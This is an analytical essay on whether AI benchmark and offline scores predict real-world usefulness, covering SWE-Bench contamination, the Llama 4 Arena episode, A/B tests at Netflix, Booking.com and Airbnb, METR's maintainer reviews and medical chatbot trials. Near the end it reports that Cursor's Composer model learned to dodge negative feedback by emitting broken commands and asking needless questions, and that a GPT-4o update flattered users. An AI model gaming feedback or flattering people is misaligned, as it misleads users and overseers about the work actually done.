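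Memorization is a realistic possibility. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorization beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic included a similar warning with Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders cannot work out how much each explanation contributed, because OpenAI did not say which tasks it had judged broken.

The leading score of 80.3% is therefore hard to interpret. The model could have solved anywhere from about 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to 100%, if it failed only broken ones. Two models a few points apart could easily swap ranks if OpenAI removed the broken tasks.

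The leading score's rise over eight months is more robust. Broken tasks could account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least 27 came from sound tasks, though contamination might have helped on those too.

Developers have since turned to other tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses grading criteria from the maintainers of open-source projects, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, compared six leading models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, scoring 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from third place (50.0%) to last (23.9%). The new tasks are larger and more varied, so SWE-2 may have been too closely tuned to the old ones, or it may be worse at larger tasks.

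Some tests are closed to outsiders. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, and gave no results for competitors. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how reviewers checked the test, what they removed, which details the grading requires but the tasks don't state, and how the test's makers limited leaks.

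### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seems well protected against contamination, because its questions come from users every day. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site, which began in 2023 as an academic project, later became LMArena and then Arena. It turns the votes, or "battles", into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

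P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena then converts these strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its Arena score of 1417. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But testers soon noticed that the leaderboard version was not the one Meta had released, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation.

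Meta had openly labeled that version as experimental, but many people assumed it was the public model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena criticized Meta for not making clear that it had customized the model to please voters.

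When LMArena added the released version of Meta's Maverick, the model ranked 32nd, below models that had been available for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version's original score may have fairly measured how much voters liked its answers, but it didn't apply to the model that developers could download.

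### Private variants and lucky scores

Meta had also been testing other versions in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private models, they collected 5,800 battles from the site and repeatedly asked unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so these counts are approximate.

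LMArena allowed developers to test several variants and did not publish scores for the ones they never released. Singh and colleagues objected that only some developers seemed to know about this, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules were public and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle.

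LMArena also said in its defense that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that a developer could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

Estimates of how much testing multiple variants raises a score vary widely. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulations. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these numbers followed from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Its own analysis found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink toward zero as new votes arrived.

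Arena's figure is more plausible as an estimate of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants typically gains about two standard errors by chance, or about 13 points. With 1,000 votes, the gain would be about 22 points. A model with a 22-point lead would win only 53% of battles, but that lead could still move it up several places.

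Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model on Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error. But the result still supports the researchers' complaint about selective publication, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would gain four places by luck.

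They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that 38-point difference is probably real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good, and new votes won't remove a real advantage. It is unclear whether the version voters prefer is also better for people who use it for other things.

### Training on Arena questions

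Developers also learn from the questions users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its data, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The dispute is mostly about the definition of "open", since adding the paper's two groups of open models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

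Several policies made access unequal. Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena's operators said they showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. Developers who served a model through their own systems could also see every question it received, while others could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

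These questions are useful for training because some of them repeat, even though the test gets new questions every day. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 questions in their sample appeared again word for word in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much Arena data could help by fine-tuning three copies of the same language model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0% of the training mix for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

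| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, but accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not improve. Singh and colleagues suggest that the gain was specific to Arena. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result is weak evidence of how real users would vote.

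The objection is reasonable because, although rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with rankings on Arena, a model trained on Arena questions might not gain as much with human voters. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, since practice at answering users' questions may make a model better at conversation without teaching it more facts. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can produce a large gain on Arena-like questions, but these may not resemble what a company's customers ask.

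Retiring a model can also distort Arena's ratings when the mix of questions changes. Questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% by December 2024. A retired model's results come from the older mix, but they still affect the ratings of models it faced. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the final ranking by retiring one model halfway through. They chose the win probabilities themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on Arena. They estimated that Arena had stopped showing 205 models to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

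Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had complained that Arena showed one of those models too rarely. Arena has since become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year.

### Arena's later rules

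LMArena adopted some of the proposed changes. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to publish a list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and to share all votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the developer did not use the new votes to choose the model. In May 2026, Arena also corrected for a bias toward the model on the left of the screen in one type of battle.

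By April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. If they release a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. This rule would have applied to a case like Llama 4.

Arena did not adopt other proposals from Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple variants with no fixed limit and provides for sharing their results privately with the developer. Readers therefore still can't tell how many versions a developer tested before a new model took first place. Arena had also promised to share all leaderboard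 votes, but the policy now commits it to releasing only part of the data.

### What an audit leaves unanswered

An audit can show that a score is inflated or too noisy to separate two models, but not how useful either model is. A model that remembers many of Django's past fixes has an inflated score on SWE-bench, though it may also be very helpful to someone who works with Django. Similarly, Llama 4 Maverick's drop from second place to 32nd is weak evidence of how well the released model would summarize a company's documents.

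Repairing a benchmark can make it less like real work. A fair benchmark has to state every requirement that its hidden tests enforce. But OpenAI notes that programmers often settle such requirements through long exchanges, and Cognition reports that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. A benchmark made only of complete, unambiguous instructions would not test whether models can work out requirements that users haven't stated.

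Arena's voting is closer to real use because people ask their own questions, but a voter can prefer an answer without running its code or following its advice. Testing whether a higher score leads to better work requires evidence from people who have to rely on the results, such as the project maintainers who have reviewed SWE-bench solutions that passed all the tests.

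## Offline scores compared with A/B tests in live products

Companies with large websites can give some users a new system and others the old one, which directly tests whether a better offline score helps users. The results vary widely. At the travel site Booking.com, offline gains in 23 model comparisons had no detectable relation to business gains. At the rental site Airbnb, offline scores and bookings rose together over several generations of a search model.

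### How Netflix tested its algorithms

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how Netflix, by 2015, tested changes to its recommendations in two stages. Engineers might start with 100 variants of a ranking algorithm that differed only in their settings. They trained each variant on data ending two days earlier, had it rank the catalog for a sample of members, and checked where it had placed the videos those members played in the two days since. One metric was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, in which a played video counts as 1 if ranked first and 0.1 if ranked tenth.

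This quick offline stage narrowed the candidates to the 5 to 10 variants that a typical A/B test compared with the current algorithm. Each member kept the same version for the whole test, usually two to six months. Netflix then checked whether members used the changed part of the product more, watched more Netflix overall and kept their subscriptions.

Several changes a year increased use of the changed part of the product, total viewing, and subscriptions. More changes increased total viewing without a detectable effect on subscriptions, and even more increased only use of the changed part. Some in this last group had just moved viewing from one row of the homepage to another.

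Netflix relied heavily on offline tests to decide what to try live, "for lack of a better option", but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not find these tests "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like".

### Why stored data favor the old system

Members mostly play the videos they see, and the old algorithm determined what they saw. An offline test nevertheless treats their plays as if they would have been the same under any algorithm.

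Suppose the current algorithm ranks film A first for 1,000 members, and 100 of them play it. Film B is in 20th place, where ten members find it and play it. A new algorithm swaps the two films, and 150 members would play B if it came first. The new algorithm is better, but the stored data contain only the 110 plays that happened under the old one:

old algorithm: (100 × 1 + 10 × 1/20) / 110 ≈ 0.91

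new algorithm: (100 × 1/20 + 10 × 1) / 110 ≈ 0.14

The penalty tends to grow as the new algorithm's choices depart from the old one's, so offline tests are more trustworthy for small adjustments than for new ideas. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wanted to account for this difference when reading offline results but were unsure how to measure it. Public leaderboards built on stored clicks or plays have the same bias, because an earlier system determined what people could click on.

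Human judgment is not a good substitute for an A/B test. Netflix compared two lists of videos similar to the series "House of Cards". People often think one list is better because its titles look more relevant and include the original version of the series. The other list, which gave more weight to popularity, won the A/B test.

### Gains too small to confirm

Netflix's retention was already so high that raising it by even 0.1 percentage points took a very meaningful improvement. Confirming such a change also takes a huge test. If a share p of members stay subscribed and each group has n members, the difference between the two groups has

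standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 50% and 2 million members per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 points. A 0.1-point difference is then two standard errors, just enough to count as significant. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give this group size, but a test that large would still miss a true 0.1-point gain about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 4 million members per group. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 0.01-point gain even half the time would take 200 million members per group, when Netflix had about 65 million in total.

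A 50% retention rate requires the largest sample. If 95% of members stayed, about 380,000 per group would be enough to detect the 0.1-point gain. But a test with ten variants and a control group would still need more than 4 million people, and Netflix preferred to test on new members, whose number depended on sign-ups. It therefore also judged algorithms by viewing time, which was strongly correlated with retention and easier to change.

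Small gains can still matter. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that years of work on recommendations and personalization reduced monthly cancellations by several percentage points, and they estimate the savings at more than $1 billion a year. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes a 0.2% increase in the number of guests with uncanceled bookings as very significant for a change to search, and difficult to achieve. A company with a thousandth of Airbnb's traffic might not detect the same improvement.

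Chance also produces false winners in A/B tests, as it does on leaderboards when a developer tests many variants. Netflix sometimes saw retention rise in a test with no increase in viewing to explain it. When Netflix repeated those tests, the gain usually disappeared.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

The best-known comparison of offline and live gains is in *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019), which draws on about 150 models that Booking.com had put into use. For 23 pairs of models, the paper plots the change in offline score against the change in a business metric. Each pair consists of a model that had already proved its value in a randomized trial and a newer model meant to replace it.

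The offline metric for models that rank options was mean reciprocal rank. For models that sort cases into two classes, it was ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The business metric, usually something like the conversion rate (the share of visitors who make a booking), came from a randomized trial of the two models.

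Most of the newer models had better offline scores, but Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline gain and business gain. With only 23 pairs, the usual calculation gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with a weak positive correlation.

The true correlation could also be stronger than the interval suggests, because A/B results vary a lot by chance. If only a quarter of the variation in the measured business changes were real, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. Pooling different products probably weakened the correlation further, since a 1% offline gain may be worth a lot in one product and nothing in another.

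Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, so the result does not mean that its models were useless. The chart is about replacing a model that already works, which is what most companies considering a new leaderboard winner would be doing.

Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. The value may be saturated, so better predictions of what travelers want would no longer produce more bookings. Customers may also find very accurate predictions unsettling.

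An offline gain may also fail to show up in an A/B test because a good new model mostly agrees with the old one. Suppose two models agree for 95% of users. Each group in the test has 1 million users, and 4% of them book under the old model. Among the 5% for whom the models differ, the new one raises the booking rate from 4% to 4.4%. The whole group's rate then rises only from 4% to 4.02%, or 200 bookings on top of 40,000. The standard error of the difference is about 0.028 percentage points, so a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

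Booking.com addresses this by comparing only the users for whom the two models disagree. In this example, that leaves 50,000 users in each group and a gain of 0.4 points, about three standard errors. That is enough to confirm the gain, although it still increases bookings by only 0.5%. With 100,000 users per group instead of a million, even this comparison could not confirm the gain, which would equal only one standard error.

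Two models can disagree more often than the difference in their accuracy suggests. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model with 80% accuracy whose successor corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5% of all cases. Accuracy rises by 5 points, but the models disagree in 15% of cases.

Offline scores also leave out speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its responses by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. If the new model in the example were slower, the delay could cancel its entire gain.

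The last explanation is that a model can become too good at predicting the wrong thing. Bookings are rare and come late, so developers often train models to predict clicks instead. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare, but fewer users booked because they had so many near-identical choices. The gain failed at step 3, where it has to improve the outcome that matters.

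These explanations came after the results, and the chart does not show which of them apply. Still, they suggest why some of Booking.com's largest improvements came from redefining the problem. In one case, its developers stopped inferring travelers' preferences from clicks and used the text of guest reviews instead. That kind of change cannot raise a leaderboard score, because every entrant has to solve the same problem.

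### Where offline gains carried over

Airbnb measured its search models offline by how high they placed the listing that a guest went on to book. For a booked listing in position i, the metric, called NDCG, equals

1 / log₂(i + 1),

which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and a third for seventh. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) charts both NDCG and bookings for a series of neural networks. The first had a single hidden layer and did no better on bookings than the tree-based model it was up against. Later networks brought gains on both measures, and the developers rank the whole effort among Airbnb's most impactful uses of machine learning.

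The chart covers only models that Airbnb launched, so it makes offline scores look more reliable than they were. A summary of the work, *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019), quotes the developers as admitting that more attempts failed than succeeded.

Even so, Airbnb's developers came to treat the offline score as a useful forecast. In *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023), they considered an NDCG gain of 0.3% enough to expect a significant rise in bookings in an A/B test. Making the existing network 50% larger would have raised NDCG by only 0.05% to 0.1%. Booking.com's chart mixed many products and two metrics, whereas Airbnb's developers had used a metric based on bookings rather than clicks on the same product for years, so they could learn roughly how much offline gain they needed.

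Companies can also test which offline metric best predicts live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large experiment of this kind at the online retailer OTTO. The researchers considered Recall@20, the share of relevant items that a system includes in its top 20 recommendations, and devised a new metric that predicted how often a click led to a purchase. The two metrics multiplied together were a good predictor of units sold. When the two conflicted, systems that favored Recall@20 sold more. The relationship between these metrics and sales may be specific to OTTO's customers, and another retailer would have to run its own live tests to check it.

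### Coding assistants

The makers of AI coding assistants now face the same problem. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, gave the agent semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording. In November 2025, Cursor reported that this raised accuracy by 12.5% on an offline test of questions about codebases. In a live A/B test, users kept only 0.3% more of the agent's code, according to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025).

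The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that nearly all of the benefit vanished. In codebases with at least 1,000 files, users kept 2.6% more code. AI Engineer points out that the overall average includes many requests for which semantic search is of little use. If smaller codebases gained nothing, the two live figures would imply that large ones made up about 12% of the activity in the test. Semantic search mattered far more for the offline questions than for users' ordinary requests.

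GitHub added a similar semantic search tool to its Copilot agent in March 2026. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that the agent finished tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor had removed semantic search from its documented list of agent capabilities by July. Cursor's pricing page referred to "Codebase search" instead, so Cursor may have replaced the feature or only renamed it.

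In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges live tests. Cursor tracks the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. In one test, a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations made a negligible difference to quality, and Cursor decided it was not worth the cost.

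Cursor has also tried to build an offline test, CursorBench, that predicts live results better. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built it after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that public benchmark scores often correlate "only loosely" with real usefulness. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, almost level with GPT-5's 74.9%, although broader tests separate the two. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' actual work. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, yet its median task description is at most a third as long as theirs.

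In March 2026 Cursor published a chart that compares offline scores with live metrics. Heloir Yan (2026) reports in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* that CursorBench's rankings matched the live metrics more closely than public benchmarks' rankings did. Yan also argues that no public benchmark has a published comparison of this kind.

That is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't verify it. Cursor keeps the tasks private and uses them to score models, including one of its own that it sells. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) gives approximate readings of both scores for four models on the chart, in which a higher CursorBench score does not go with a better live result. These readings may be wrong, and four models are too few to refute Cursor's claim, but they are a reason to want the underlying numbers.

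### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test measures only how its participants behave while it runs, and their early reactions can make a change look better or worse than it is. When Netflix changed its recommendations, existing members' viewing could rise just because they saw titles they hadn't noticed before. When it changed how search worked, test results could look bad until members got used to the change. New members had no old habits to unlearn, but their first month was free, so few canceled during the first weeks of a test. A six-month test also can't detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

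Effects on people outside the test are even harder to measure. A member who likes the recommendations may persuade a friend to subscribe, but that subscription will not count toward either group. Netflix tried to estimate such effects by comparing countries where it had made a change with countries where it had not, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call the estimates "quite unreliable".

The two groups in an A/B test can also affect each other when they compete for the same limited supply. Suppose a travel site has 100 rooms left, and each group would normally book 50. A new ranking helps its users find rooms faster, so they book 60 and leave 40 for the other group. The test shows a 50% advantage, but if everyone had the new ranking, the site would still sell 100 rooms. Tests of coding assistants often leave out effects on the user's coworkers. The Keep Rate, for example, does not include the time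 they spend reviewing the agent's code.

A company can also measure the wrong outcome. Netflix could have measured how quickly members started watching something, but a member who reads more about each title may start later and choose better. Counting hours watched gives a long series too much credit compared with a film.

The risk grows when developers train a model directly on live reactions. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor did this with its Composer model, releasing a new version every five hours. Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid negative feedback by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A version that avoided hard edits could have a higher Keep Rate while doing less of the work, because users can't delete an edit that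 the model never made. Users' approval can be an equally poor target. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its A/B test, but the company withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

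## Benchmark scores compared with results when people use the system

An A/B test needs a live product with many users, but researchers can also ask the people who would have to accept a model's work to review it, or compare people who have the model with people who don't. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. In medicine, language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but members of the public who consulted them did so in only 34%. One of those models did, however, help clinicians in Kenya make fewer errors.

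### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, expect code to follow the project's conventions and be easy for others to read and change, as well as pass the project's tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported how four maintainers judged solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the other two on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool.

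The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5 and four Claude models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, wrote the code, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, but acknowledges that they might have recognized old code or guessed from the style.

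The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR takes this as the rate at which such a review accepts good work, and divides by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = share accepted / 0.68.

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests. METR assumed the maintainers would reject any AI solution that failed the tests.

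On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The baseline's usual 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human changes affected AI-written ones equally. Treating every failed test as a rejection could exaggerate the gap, since correct work fails some of SWE-bench's tests. But when maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks, they found a valid solution to only one of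 the tasks.

Some rejected solutions were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. Newer models made less serious mistakes. Claude 4 Opus had a barely higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality.

A small lead on the automated tests could disappear when maintainers reviewed the code. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes based on the automated tests but 2 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, while Claude 4 Opus's fell from 35 minutes to 4. These estimates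 are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but they are a reason to distrust a lead this small.

Larger gains partly carried over, since maintainers accepted more work from later models. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5, so this is weak evidence that the gap was widening. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

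METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The reviews themselves were unrealistic too. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR asked them not to reject solutions for lacking new tests, which favored the AI. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the size of the gap may be quite different for late-2026 models.

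### A benchmark built around maintainers' standards

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's work as a reason for building a test of whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The first version, released in June 2026, had 150 tasks.

For every task, a maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. Software then applies the criteria:

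- Hidden tests check whether the code works. If a correct solution uses different function names from the tests, a language model adapts the tests to it, which avoids one of the faults in SWE-bench.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.
- Other checks look for changes to files or lines that the agent had no reason to touch.
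- A language model judges qualities such as readability.

A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had listed this as a problem that would block the change.

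Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode in June with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition made the test harder in October with FrontierCode 2.0. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The top three scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Grok 4.7. Grok had been within six points of Astra on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

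Fable's score of 49.1% may understate the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share that passes is at least as high as the score. The standard may also be stricter than real practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition had found subtle errors in the original.

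FrontierCode addresses many of the complaints in METR's study, but it remains an automated test. Its criteria are predictions of what a maintainer would say, and the agent still can't respond to review comments. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Repeating METR's blind review on a sample of FrontierCode solutions would show how well the benchmark's scores predict maintainers' decisions.

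### Do developers finish sooner?

Even code that a maintainer would merge may not save anyone time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

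The leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, a real improvement over earlier models. Yet skilled developers working on code they knew well got slower when they used AI. METR thinks the gap between automated tests and maintainers' reviews makes this slowdown slightly less surprising.

The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, using AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (range: 38% cut to 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (range: 15% cut to 9% increase). Both ranges include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

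The main problem with the trial is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 68. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show no benefit.

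Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. Some developers also abandoned tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

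More recent estimates are based on how much code developers produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good as before and no wordier, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's merged work would, by AI models' estimates, have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

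These figures make it hard to believe that current agents still slow such developers down. But the developers work at companies that build the agents, and writing more code doesn't necessarily create more value. A trial would have to measure how much needed work the developers finished and how long other people spent reviewing it.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Raman and colleagues drew partly on a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford for their point that conversations alone can't show whether patients benefit. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would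 at home.

When the models received each full scenario in a single prompt, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56%, according to Raman and colleagues' summary of the results. People using the models named a relevant condition in 34% of cases and chose the right course of action in 44%, no better than the control group.

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to trace where the correct diagnoses were lost.

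| Test condition | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model answers a single message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 |
| Model takes part in a longer conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

A benchmark that used real patients' messages and longer conversations could detect the first two losses, which total 31 points. It would miss the last 30 points, which were lost between the conversation with the model and the participant's own answer. By these figures, participants left almost half of the correct diagnoses that came up in conversation out of their final answers. The split between the losses is approximate, because it comes from one trial and the size of each loss can depend on the order in which the conditions change.

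Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but the results did not predict how human participants would do. These participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail than a written scenario provides and has a stronger reason to pay attention to the answer, so actual patients might do better or worse.

### Clinicians with an AI assistant

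A study in Kenya had a more favorable result with one of the same models. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o. It checked the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read the comments that came with a red signal, but they could decide what to do.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed records from a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. There was no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward. Penda and OpenAI say the reductions in errors depended on fitting the tool into the clinic's routine and actively encouraging clinicians to use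 it.

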